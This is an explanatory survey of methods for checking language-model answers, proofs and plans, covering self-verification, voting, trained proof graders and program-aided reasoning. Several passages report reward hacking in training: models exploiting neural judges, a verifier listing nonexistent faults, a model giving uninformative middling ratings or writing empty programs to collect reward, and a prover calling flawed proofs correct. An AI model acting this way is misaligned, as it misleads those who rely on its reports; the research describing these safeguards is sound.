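# Verifying language-model reasoning and plans: self-verification, program execution and feasibility checks

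## What is checked, and how a check can be wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the text is correct, so people who use models for mathematics, programming or planning need some way to tell good output from bad. This step is usually called verification. Here, a *candidate* is a proposed answer, proof, program or plan, and a *verifier* is whatever checks it. The verifier can be an ordinary program, a person, a second model, or the model that produced the candidate. When a model checks its own candidate, the check is called *self-verification*.

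Language models can now produce candidate solutions faster than human referees can check them. In 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees had to read 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and the organisers must repeat this work for every new system.

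### Four objects of checking

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a short word problem as an example. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many apples does it have? The correct answer is 9, but in the paper's example, a model that gives only an answer replies 27.

Comparing the **final answer** with an answer key takes less work than any other check, but it ignores how the model reached that answer. Suppose the model calculates 23 − 20 + 6 by writing that 23 − 20 = 4 and that 4 + 6 = 9. Both steps are wrong, but the final answer is right. To catch such errors, a verifier has to judge the **written reasoning** step by step. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which one early model had reached the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in two of them.

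The model could instead write a **program or formal translation**, here the expression 23 − 20 + 6, and let a computer evaluate it, which eliminates arithmetic errors. But if the model wrote (23 − 20) × 6, the computer would correctly return 18, and this wouldn't show that the expression doesn't match the apple problem. Translating ordinary language into code, logic or a planning language is called *formalisation*, and it needs a separate check.

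To check a **plan**, a verifier has to track what each step changes, because there is no single number to compare with an answer key and more than one plan may work. Suppose a coat is at a cash-only dry cleaner and its owner is at home with an empty wallet. A model proposes that the owner walk to the cleaner, pay and collect the coat, walk to the bank, withdraw cash and go home. The plan includes every action needed, but in the wrong order. By tracking the cash and the coat, the verifier can find that the owner has no money to pay the cleaner. A plan is *feasible* if every step can be taken when its turn comes and no constraint is broken, and *valid* if it also reaches the goal. Going to the bank, withdrawing cash and walking home is feasible but not valid, because the coat is still at the cleaner.

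The effort a check takes depends heavily on which of these objects it covers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, compares three kinds of mathematical output. Software can grade final answers at scale. Written proofs show more of a model's ability, but human experts remain the most reliable graders. Proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every inference, can be graded much more dependably but are much harder to write. In May 2026 the best model proved 17% of a set of research-level statements in Lean, while scoring 98% on the written proofs of the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. The two sets of problems differ in difficulty, so the gap overstates how much harder it is to write proofs in Lean. The gap has also been closing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that on 1 August OpenAI released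 results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates.

### The recurring benchmarks

Three collections of problems come up again and again in this literature.

- **GSM8K** contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic; Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
- **MATH** contains 12,500 high-school competition problems, on which language models scored between 3% and 7% when Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) published *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*.
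- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets 15 problems in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, as *TeamTR* (2026) describes it; two papers a year give 30 problems, and GPT-5.5 reached 97% on those of 2026.

Graders score all three by matching the final answer against a key. Outside a benchmark there is usually no key, so the verifier has to judge the candidate without already knowing the right answer.

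### Where the candidates come from

In *chain-of-thought reasoning*, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues prompted this by putting eight worked examples before the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an early rise on GSM8K from 16% to 47% and notes that the technique has since become standard. However, an outside verifier does not always have access to the steps. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), an Anthropic model used 755 and 1,627 tokens (words or pieces of words) on two AIME problems, while its visible reply was only a short final claim.

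Because generation involves chance, a model can produce different candidates for the same question. *Sampling* means collecting many candidates and then choosing among them. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem, had a separately trained verifier score each one, and returned the highest-scoring one. This improved performance about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

*Self-consistency* chooses an answer without a verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought, kept only the final answers, and returned the most common one. With Google's PaLM model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They attributed the gain to correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. The vote can therefore succeed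 even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point for a model that is right only 30% of the time. Out of every 100 answers, the 30 correct ones win easily if the other 70 are spread over ten different numbers, but they lose if 40 of those 70 give the same wrong answer because of a shared misreading of the question.

Voting also requires that correct answers can match. Two correct plans may have almost no steps in common, so they would not count as votes for the same answer. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested voting with 15 samples from GPT-4 on tasks that have many different correct answers. Accuracy rose only from 5% to 6% on a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and from 40% to 42% on plans for stacking blocks.

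*Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards* uses the check during training. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the answer with a key or runs the code on test cases, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the method its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded correct results and a prescribed layout but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to re-examine its own steps without being instructed to. DeepSeek did not use another neural network as the judge on these tasks, because models under large-scale training learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

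### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier that returns a plain yes or no can err in two ways. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it passes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Papers usually call these the "false positive rate" and "false negative rate". Users most want to know how far to trust a candidate that has passed. Unlike either error rate, the *precision* measures this. It is the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

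Suppose a model produces 100 candidates, of which 40 are correct. The verifier accepts 85% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 15% and its false acceptance rate is 20%. It therefore accepts 34 correct candidates and 12 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, is 34 out of 46, or 74%.

On a harder problem, where only 5 of 100 candidates are correct, the same verifier would on average pass 4.25 of the correct candidates and 19 of the 95 wrong ones.

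| | 40 of 100 correct | 5 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted (85%) | 34 | 4.25 |
| Wrong candidates accepted (20%) | 12 | 19 |
| All accepted | 46 | 23.25 |
| Precision | 74% | 18% |

The verifier has not changed at all, and yet more than four in five of the candidates it passes are now wrong. *MatryoshkaThinking* (2025) gives the general formula. Write *p* for the share of candidates that are correct, *t* for the share of correct ones accepted and *f* for the false acceptance rate; then

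precision = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by *t*/*f*, here 4.25, whatever the starting odds. When they start at 1 to 19, an accepted candidate is still more likely to be wrong than right. Eliminating false rejections would help little, since a verifier that accepted all 5 correct candidates and still passed 20% of the wrong ones would have a precision of only 21%. To get back to 74% on the harder problem with *t* unchanged, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.6%.

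Drawing more samples does not fix this. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, consider a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer, and show that the system's accuracy approaches the verifier's precision. They call the difference between that precision and the model's unaided accuracy the *verifier gain*. In the example, the gain is 34 percentage points on the easier problem and 13 on the harder one. On the harder problem, the system would stop after four or five samples on average, usually with a wrong answer.

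The arithmetic assumes that the two error rates stay fixed, but they vary with the task and can worsen as the search widens. With GPT-4 as the judge, Stechly and colleagues measured false acceptance rates from under 1% to nearly 19%, depending on the task. When Cobbe and colleagues gave their verifier more candidates to rank, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly.

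Correct candidates are very rare in research mathematics. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google model on 700 conjectures listed as open, used model-based checking to filter the results, and gave the remaining candidates to human experts. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the system solved four of the 700 on its own. With so few correct solutions, even a good first filter would pass mostly errors, so human review is hard to do without.

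False rejection gets less attention, perhaps because a discarded correct answer is harder to notice. Sometimes the scoring program misses an answer because of its formatting. The one in *The Price of Thinking* reads only the last answer line of a response, so a model that states the right number and then garbles its final line gets no credit. In other cases, the verifier cannot reliably recognize a correct solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that two problems were removed for this reason in July 2026 from another benchmark, which had a purpose-built verifier program for each of its 50 problems.

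### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong candidate and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one, both judged against a stated formal description of the task. Neither property is useful alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. If a verifier accepts everything, its precision is the share of candidates that are correct. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) includes such a verifier as the weakest check in a comparison of weak and strong checks on programs.

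For some tasks, a check can accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one. Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. A few lines of code can check a colouring by going through the links and rejecting it if any link joins two points of the same colour. Test cases for a program are a weaker check. If the tests are right, a correct program passes them all, but a wrong program may also pass if it fails only on inputs that nobody tested.

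A checker is sound only relative to a stated formal description. A sound arithmetic checker will pass (23 − 20) × 6 = 18 because the equation is true, but it does not check whether the equation fits the cafeteria problem.

### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers disagree about which verifier to trust. Some would let the model check itself, since it can read any kind of candidate and needs no formal description. Others want the model to write a program and a computer to do the calculation. Those who favour logic have the model translate the question into formal constraints for a *solver*, a program that determines whether the constraints can all hold together or whether a statement follows from them. Another proposal, for plans, is to have the model suggest a sequence of actions and an outside validator simulate it to check whether it works.

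Four questions divide these views:

- Does judging a plan, where each step changes the situation that the next one meets, call for a different check from judging an answer?
- Is checking easier than solving when a language model does the checking?
- Does a correct answer show that the reasoning behind it was correct?
- Does the thing that passed the check match the question someone asked, and the world in which they will use the result?

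## The case for letting a model check its own answers

Self-verification is the easiest check to set up, since it needs neither test cases nor a second network. There is also reason to expect it to work, because verification is often simpler than generation, as OpenAI remarked when it presented the trained verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer only requires multiplying 89 by 97.

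A single check doesn't have to be very accurate. If a model approves the correct answer even a little more often than it approves any wrong one, averaging the verdicts from many checks will rank the correct answer first. But models that only reread their own work tend to miss their mistakes, so the methods below either ask the model an easier question than "Is this right?" or train it to answer that question better.

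### Working backwards from the answer

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-step method that turns the check into a new problem for the model to solve. The paper's example question, which Bhatt gives in full in *Self-Verification Prompting*, is how many more apples Jackie has than Adam if Jackie has 10 and Adam has 8.

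1. The model answers the question several times, using chain-of-thought reasoning. Here it produces two different answers, 18 and 2.
2. It rewrites the question and each answer as a statement of fact: "Jackie has 18 more apples than Adam", and the same with 2.
3. A simple text-matching rule hides one number of the original question behind an X. For the first candidate, the new problem is that Jackie has X apples, Adam has 8, and Jackie has 18 more than Adam. What is X?
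4. The model solves the new problem several times, and a program counts how often the reply equals the hidden number, 10.
5. The candidate with the most hits becomes the final answer.

In the example, the candidate 18 scores 1 and the candidate 2 scores 4, so the method returns 2. The correct solution to the problem built on 18 is X = 26, which contradicts the question. The one hit for 18 must therefore come from a second mistake, such as calculating 18 − 8 = 10, which is an easy mistake to make. The method can fail when a model repeats a misreading. A model that reads "more than" as "altogether" will add 10 and 8 to get 18, and if it misreads the backward problem in the same way, it will recover the 10 and confirm its own error.

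Hiding only one number can also give a useless test. Weng and colleagues describe a worker, Dana, who earns $13 an hour and works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. The question asks for her weekend earnings, which are $169. Nobody can recover Friday's hours from that figure, and when the method hid them, the correct answer scored 0. When it hid Saturday's hours, the same answer scored 8. The method therefore hides each number in turn and adds up the hits. If the question contains *R* numbers and the model tries each backward problem *P* times, the score of a candidate *y* is

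score(*y*) = Σ (*p* = 1 to *P*) Σ (*r* = 1 to *R*) 1{the model's value for number *r* on try *p* is the true one},

where 1{…} counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Many questions contain no numbers to hide. For these, Weng and colleagues list all the facts together with the candidate answer and ask the model whether they are correct, true or false. The score is a single sum, the number of "True" replies over *P* tries. (The printed formula swaps the two labels, putting the name of the true-or-false variant beside the double sum and the name of the number-hiding variant beside the single one.) The true-or-false question is closer to plain rereading and generally did worse on arithmetic. In one example the correct answer is 36 lemons, 24 for four ordinary gallons of lemonade and 12 for a gallon twice as tart. When asked the true-or-false question, the model doubled the 24 instead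 of the 6 lemons in one ordinary gallon, got 48, and rejected the correct answer. When it had to recover a hidden number, it set up the right equation and confirmed the 36.

The method raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, from 60.81% to 65.14% on GSM8K, using five candidates per question and ten tries per backward problem. An older, weaker model improved only from 13.84% to 13.92%.

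The gain also shrank when a better procedure produced the candidates. Self-consistency alone reached 78.00%, far above what the backward check had achieved, and using the check to choose between the two most common answers raised this only to 78.32%. For candidates from PAL, a method in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it, accuracy rose from 72.02% to 72.89%. The backward check also takes a lot of computation, since checking five different candidates for a question with three numbers requires 150 backward solutions.

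Weng and colleagues also looked separately at problems where a check could make a difference because the candidates included one correct answer and at least one wrong one. On the 601 such problems in GSM8K, the check picked the correct candidate 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice, so the backward scores carry information about correctness. But the model's single most likely answer was already right on 53.4% of these problems, so the check improved accuracy by 5.5 points. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, the gain was 17.8 points. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, later combined backward checks with voting, because voting stops improving once further samples no longer change the winner.

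### Scoring hundreds of candidates

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, asked a model directly whether answers were correct, and did so thousands of times. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, both to write the candidate answers and to check them.

The model writes 200 candidate solutions, then checks each one 50 times in separate conversations. In each check, it rewrites the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and returns 1 if it judges the final answer correct and 0 if not. Each candidate's score is the average of its 50 results, and the method selects the candidate with the highest score.

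The exception is when the three best candidates score within five percentage points of one another and disagree on the final answer. The model then compares them two at a time, looking for where the two solutions diverge and deciding which is right at each point. It repeats every comparison 100 times, and the candidate that wins the most match-ups becomes the answer.

The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a benchmark with a mathematics part that draws on recent competitions and a reasoning part made up of logic and spatial puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview was the company's first public model trained to reason at length before answering.

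| | AIME 2024, second paper (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-verification over 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one try | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Newer models score far higher, but the comparison between the second and third rows still matters because voting and self-verification both used 200 samples. Each figure comes from a single run, and a lead of four questions on a 15-question exam is weak evidence. The lead of 22 puzzles on LiveBench Reasoning is harder to attribute to chance.

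One AIME problem shows how checking can succeed where voting has no chance. It asks for the number of triples of non-negative integers (*a*, *b*, *c*) that add up to 300 and satisfy

*a*²*b* + *a*²*c* + *b*²*a* + *b*²*c* + *c*²*a* + *c*²*b* = 6,000,000.

The two conditions reduce to (100 − *a*)(100 − *b*)(100 − *c*) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100, which gives 601 triples. Of the 200 samples, 124 answered 1, perhaps because they found the solution 100, 100, 100 and stopped there. Only one answered 601. A majority vote returns 1, and drawing more samples won't help, because the vote converges on the model's most common answer. On the AIME paper as a whole, voting over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than voting over 50. The checks gave the one correct solution a score of 0.98 and the solutions ending in 1 no more than 0.36.

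The runner-up in the same case was 6, a wrong answer that eleven samples gave and the model marked correct in 76% of its checks. Averaging removes chance variation between verdicts but not a steady tendency to approve a particular mistake, so with 5,000 checks instead of 50, the answer 6 would still score about 0.76. The method succeeded because one sample was correct and scored even higher. Without that sample, the method would have returned 6 with a score that looks acceptable.

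The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues did worse once the search grew too wide, but Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of candidates over the range they tested. They looked only at questions that had at least one correct candidate and that voting had not already solved. They attribute the rise to differences in quality among correct solutions. Some skip a step or contain a harmless slip, and a careful check may reject them. With more samples, at least one correct solution is more likely to be clean enough to pass nearly every time.

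Zhao and colleagues had the model rewrite each candidate solution before judging it. A chain of thought is a good format for finding a solution, but it wanders, and a reader can't easily tell which claims support which. In a test on 120 candidates for AIME problems, the model wrongly rejected 7% of correct solutions and wrongly accepted 7% of incorrect ones when it rewrote them first. Without rewriting, the rates were 11% and 12%. (The paper uses "false positive" for a correct solution marked wrong, the reverse of the usual sense.) On easier problems from MATH, the difference was only one or two percentage points. The model did worse when it split a solution into pieces and checked each in a separate conversation, accepting 23% of wrong MATH candidates.

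Each check uses about 13,000 tokens, so 10,000 checks for one question use 130 million tokens and cost roughly $650 at the prices of the time. Checking every candidate ten times and then discarding the weakest cut the cost to about $200, and using a smaller Gemini model as the verifier cut it to $12. With the smaller verifier, the system still solved 7 of the 15 AIME problems.

### Comparing candidates with one another

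Head-to-head comparisons raised the number of MATH problems that self-verification solved from 457, slightly fewer than voting solved, to 467. The three best candidates on this benchmark had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores hardly separated them. Zhao and colleagues point to a known weakness of models, which often overlook errors they have to search for but can recognise them once they know where to look. The point where two conflicting solutions to the same problem diverge is a good place to look for an error.

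Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, built a method on such pairwise comparisons, mainly for programming problems, where voting isn't available because two correct programs rarely match. They first show how selection can fail when a model rates each candidate alone from 1 to 10. In one case, the model gave 12 of 16 programs the top mark, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. In another, it gave the only correct program of 16 an 8 and a wrong one a 10. Comparing programs in pairs led to a correct choice both times.

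In each comparison, the model sees two candidates *i* and *j* and gives them ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ from 1 to 10. The comparison counts for more if the ratings lie far apart:

*w*ᵢⱼ = max(|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / 9, *τ*),

where *τ* is a small minimum weight. Candidate *i* gets *v*ᵢⱼ = 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its overall score is the weighted share of wins:

*μ*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ.

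Suppose a candidate wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7. If *τ* is below 0.11, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and the candidate's score is 0.86. A plain count of wins would give 0.5.

Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, and comparing them all would take too much compute. Singh and colleagues therefore borrowed the Swiss system from chess tournaments. Every candidate first goes through a minimum number of comparisons, and then the method pairs candidates with similar scores, because those outcomes are the least certain. On a set of 131 recent programming problems, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reached about 76% accuracy with 48 comparisons per problem, compared with 72.5% when the pairs were random. The largest gains came on the hard problems, where a single try succeeded 40.2% of the time and the tournament's winner 63.9%.

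A harder test used 300 real issues from public Python projects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate repairs for each issue, then chose one by reading only the issue and the proposed changes, without running any code. Taking the first repair solved 26.3% of the issues, rating each repair separately solved 28.3%, and comparing repairs in pairs solved 33.3%.

Pairwise comparison ranks candidates without deciding whether any of them is good enough, so a tournament among sixteen programs produces a winner even if all of them are wrong. Zhao's averaged verdicts share this limit to a lesser degree. Pairwise comparison is therefore much more useful for choosing which answer to submit than for deciding whether to rely on an answer at all.

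### Training a model to find faults

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well models check answers without this machinery. They collected hard cases left over from their experiments, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and asked other models to judge the solutions one at a time. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, recognised only 31% of the wrong solutions, and o1-preview recognised 69%. Zhao and colleagues thought ordinary training could close this gap, and much later work has tried to do so.

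Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, including its own. A proof has no final answer to check against an answer key, and models trained only on final answers often approve proofs with obvious gaps. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had an earlier model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

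The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, its reward in training is

*R*_format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *R*_format is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise. This formula has a loophole. A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score collects the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model trained on further expert ratings to judge whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating, *R*_meta, became a third factor:

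*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta, with *R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate than before. The meta-verifier supplied both quality figures, so they show that the training reached its target but are weaker evidence of how a mathematician would rate the reports.

Next came the model that writes the proofs. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. Its training therefore rewarded the assessment as well as the proof:

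*R* = *R*_format × (0.76 × *R*_Y + 0.24 × *R*_Z).

Here *R*_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and *R*_Z is the reward for the self-assessment. *R*_Z is again the product of *R*_score and *R*_meta, but with the verifier's score in place of the experts' score. If a proof deserves 0, the model receives nothing for claiming a perfect score and 0.24 for admitting the failure and describing the faults accurately. If a proof deserves 0.5, the model receives a total of 0.62 for an accurate assessment and at most 0.50 for claiming perfection. It receives the full 1 only for a correct proof that it recognises as correct. The formula therefore rewards the model for finding a fault, and rewards it more for repairing the fault before submitting the proof.

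As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to spot, and expert grading became slow. Shao and colleagues replaced expert grading with repeated machine checks. The verifier wrote many reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier examined every report that claimed a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed none of the claimed faults, the proof got a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels.

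For the hardest problems, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, writing a report each time. It then used the reports to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 points out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned part of the marks for a fifth.

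A proof passes in this system if the model checks it 64 times and finds no flaw. How much assurance this gives depends on the kind of flaw. If the model has a 5% chance of noticing a certain flaw on each reading, and the readings are independent, it will miss the flaw all 64 times with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If the chance per reading is 1%, that probability rises to about 53%. A false lemma that the model consistently treats as true will pass no matter how many times the model checks the proof.

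The mathematicians' grades suggest that such blind spots were uncommon on these contests. When the model fully solved a problem, its proof had passed every check, and when it didn't, it had usually identified the real faults itself. But this evidence covers 24 problems of a familiar type.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports less favourable results for advanced mathematics. It counts a rejection as correct only if the model's reasons also agree with those of expert annotators. By that measure the best verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected 55.8% of the invalid proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b recognised more than 95% of the valid proofs but only 32.0% of the invalid ones. Scoring only the verdicts raised the average rejection rate for invalid proofs by 12.3 points, so the models rejected some of these proofs for the wrong reasons.

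Answer keys make it easy to teach a model to judge whether a solution is wrong, but they don't show where the error is. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, taught a model to find errors without human graders. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct reference. They gave two copies of a model the same flawed attempt to review, but gave the reference only to one copy, the teacher. Training moved the other copy's probabilities for each next word of its review towards the teacher's. A second term in the training objective rewarded correct verdicts. After training, this second copy, the student, can review solutions without references.

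They tested the result in a loop. One model writes a solution, the verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the writer revises, for up to 20 rounds. The writer was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the test problems were ones it rarely or never solved. The figures are the percentages of problems solved.

| Science questions | Solved in no trial run beforehand | Solved in under 20% of trial runs |
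|---|---|---|
| No verification | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Untrained self-verification | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Self-trained verification | 21.0 | 42.4 |

Untrained self-verification added almost nothing here, so the benefit came from the training. The gains were smaller on mathematics, where the writer scored 27.4% on the less difficult problem set with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. In the untrained loop, the verifier's scores rose from round to round but accuracy did not improve. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's precision was three to five times higher. Wu and Raghunathan also added a meta-verifier like the one used by Shao and colleagues and saw little effect, though they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of the original.

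### Learning to solve by learning to check

If checking and solving draw on the same abilities, practice at one might improve the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in both directions. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models. One version learned to solve mathematics problems. The other learned only to judge whether its own solutions were correct, with no reward for solving problems. Its training batches contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

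The versions trained only to check answers solved problems about as well as the versions trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smallest model reached 21.7% after training as a checker and 20.2% after training as a solver, and the largest reached 38.4% and 38.9%, respectively. The largest model also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem when trained as a checker. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to the model being better at judging when to recheck its work, so that it avoids rechecks that change nothing.

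Learning to solve problems barely improved the smallest model's checking. It judged another model's solutions correctly 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to solve, and 62.3% after learning to check. For the largest model, however, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same checking accuracy, 68.8% and 69.5%, and the version trained to check solved fewer problems on the 2025 AIME, 11.7% against 18.1%. These models are all small by current standards, and the advantage of learning to check was already smaller for the largest of them than for the smallest.

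Wu and Raghunathan found a related effect with a different design. They continued training a writer that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, this time inside the loop, with the verifier commenting on each attempt and a reward based on the correctness of the final version. On the easier set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of the writer's first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no gain.

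These results favour training a single model to both answer and check. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose external judges brought only marginal gains to specialised models. They argue that such judges, having been trained on other models' answers, are poorly suited to a model's output once training has changed how it writes. They therefore trained answering and checking together in one process.

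Joint training can teach a model to give uninformative ratings, as Singh and colleagues found when they trained a model to write programs and to compare them in pairs. They used test cases to determine which programs were correct, and rewarded the model separately for writing correct programs and for rating them accurately. Without further constraints, the model learned to give every program a middling rating, which avoided large errors but did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Singh and colleagues prevented this by giving no reward for a rating more than 0.2 away from the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

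The second failure was that the model could earn the checking reward by writing empty programs and rating them at zero, since an empty program is easy to recognise as wrong. To remove that incentive, the researchers trained the checking skill only on pairs with at least one correct program. With both safeguards, the model's first attempts on a set of competition programming problems were correct 8.7 percentage points more often than after ordinary training.

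## The case for handing the calculation to a program

When a language model checks its own arithmetic, it can repeat the mistake it made in the solution. Having the model write a program avoids this, because an interpreter, the software that runs code, does the arithmetic. If the answer is still wrong, the error is almost always in the code the model wrote.

### Writing the reasoning as code

In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning as a Python program. The prompt contains a few worked examples whose steps are lines of code, with the final answers left out. The model writes a program for the new question, the interpreter runs it once, and the output is the answer.

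In one of their examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. With a few comments added, the program is:

```
money_initial = 23
bagels = 5
bagel_cost = 3                       # dollars per bagel
money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost    # 15
money_left = money_initial - money_spent
answer = money_left                  # 8
```

The model determines the steps, multiplying 5 by 3 and subtracting the result from 23, and the interpreter only carries them out. The same division of labour applies to less numerical questions. To count the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs and fridges, the model has to pick out the potatoes, onions, cabbage, cauliflower and lettuce, and the interpreter adds up their quantities to get 7.

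Another group published *program-of-thoughts prompting* shortly afterwards. Gao and colleagues describe it as conceptually similar to PAL, though that group tested it only on mathematical problems.

The table compares PAL with two other ways of prompting code-davinci-002, the model that Weng and colleagues also used. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K in which a random number of up to seven digits replaces one number in each question.

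| Problems solved (%) | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| PAL | 72.0 | 61.2 |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for GSM-Hard, 20.1% for chain of thought and 61.5% for PAL.)

The model might have failed on large numbers because it misunderstood what to do or because it got the arithmetic wrong. To find out which, Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of chains of thought, one for the original question and one for the version with the large number. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so arithmetic was the main problem.

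The size of the gap on GSM-Hard should be treated with some caution because PAL also produced most of the answer key. For the 71% of questions whose original version a PAL program had solved, Gao and colleagues put the new number into that program and recorded its output as the correct answer. For most of the others, they sampled more programs until one solved the original, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand. A program can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, but they found no errors in the 25 programs they inspected.

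Some of the altered questions also make no sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. A program that follows the original reasoning returns −46,593,607 without an error, because the interpreter does not check whether a number of cars can be negative.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from running the code or from writing it. When the model wrote the program and then worked out the output itself, it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K problems, little more than when it answered with no reasoning. The benefit therefore depended on running the code, but the way the model wrote the program mattered too. It solved 47.8% when it wrote each program as a single expression, such as 5 + 2 + 2.

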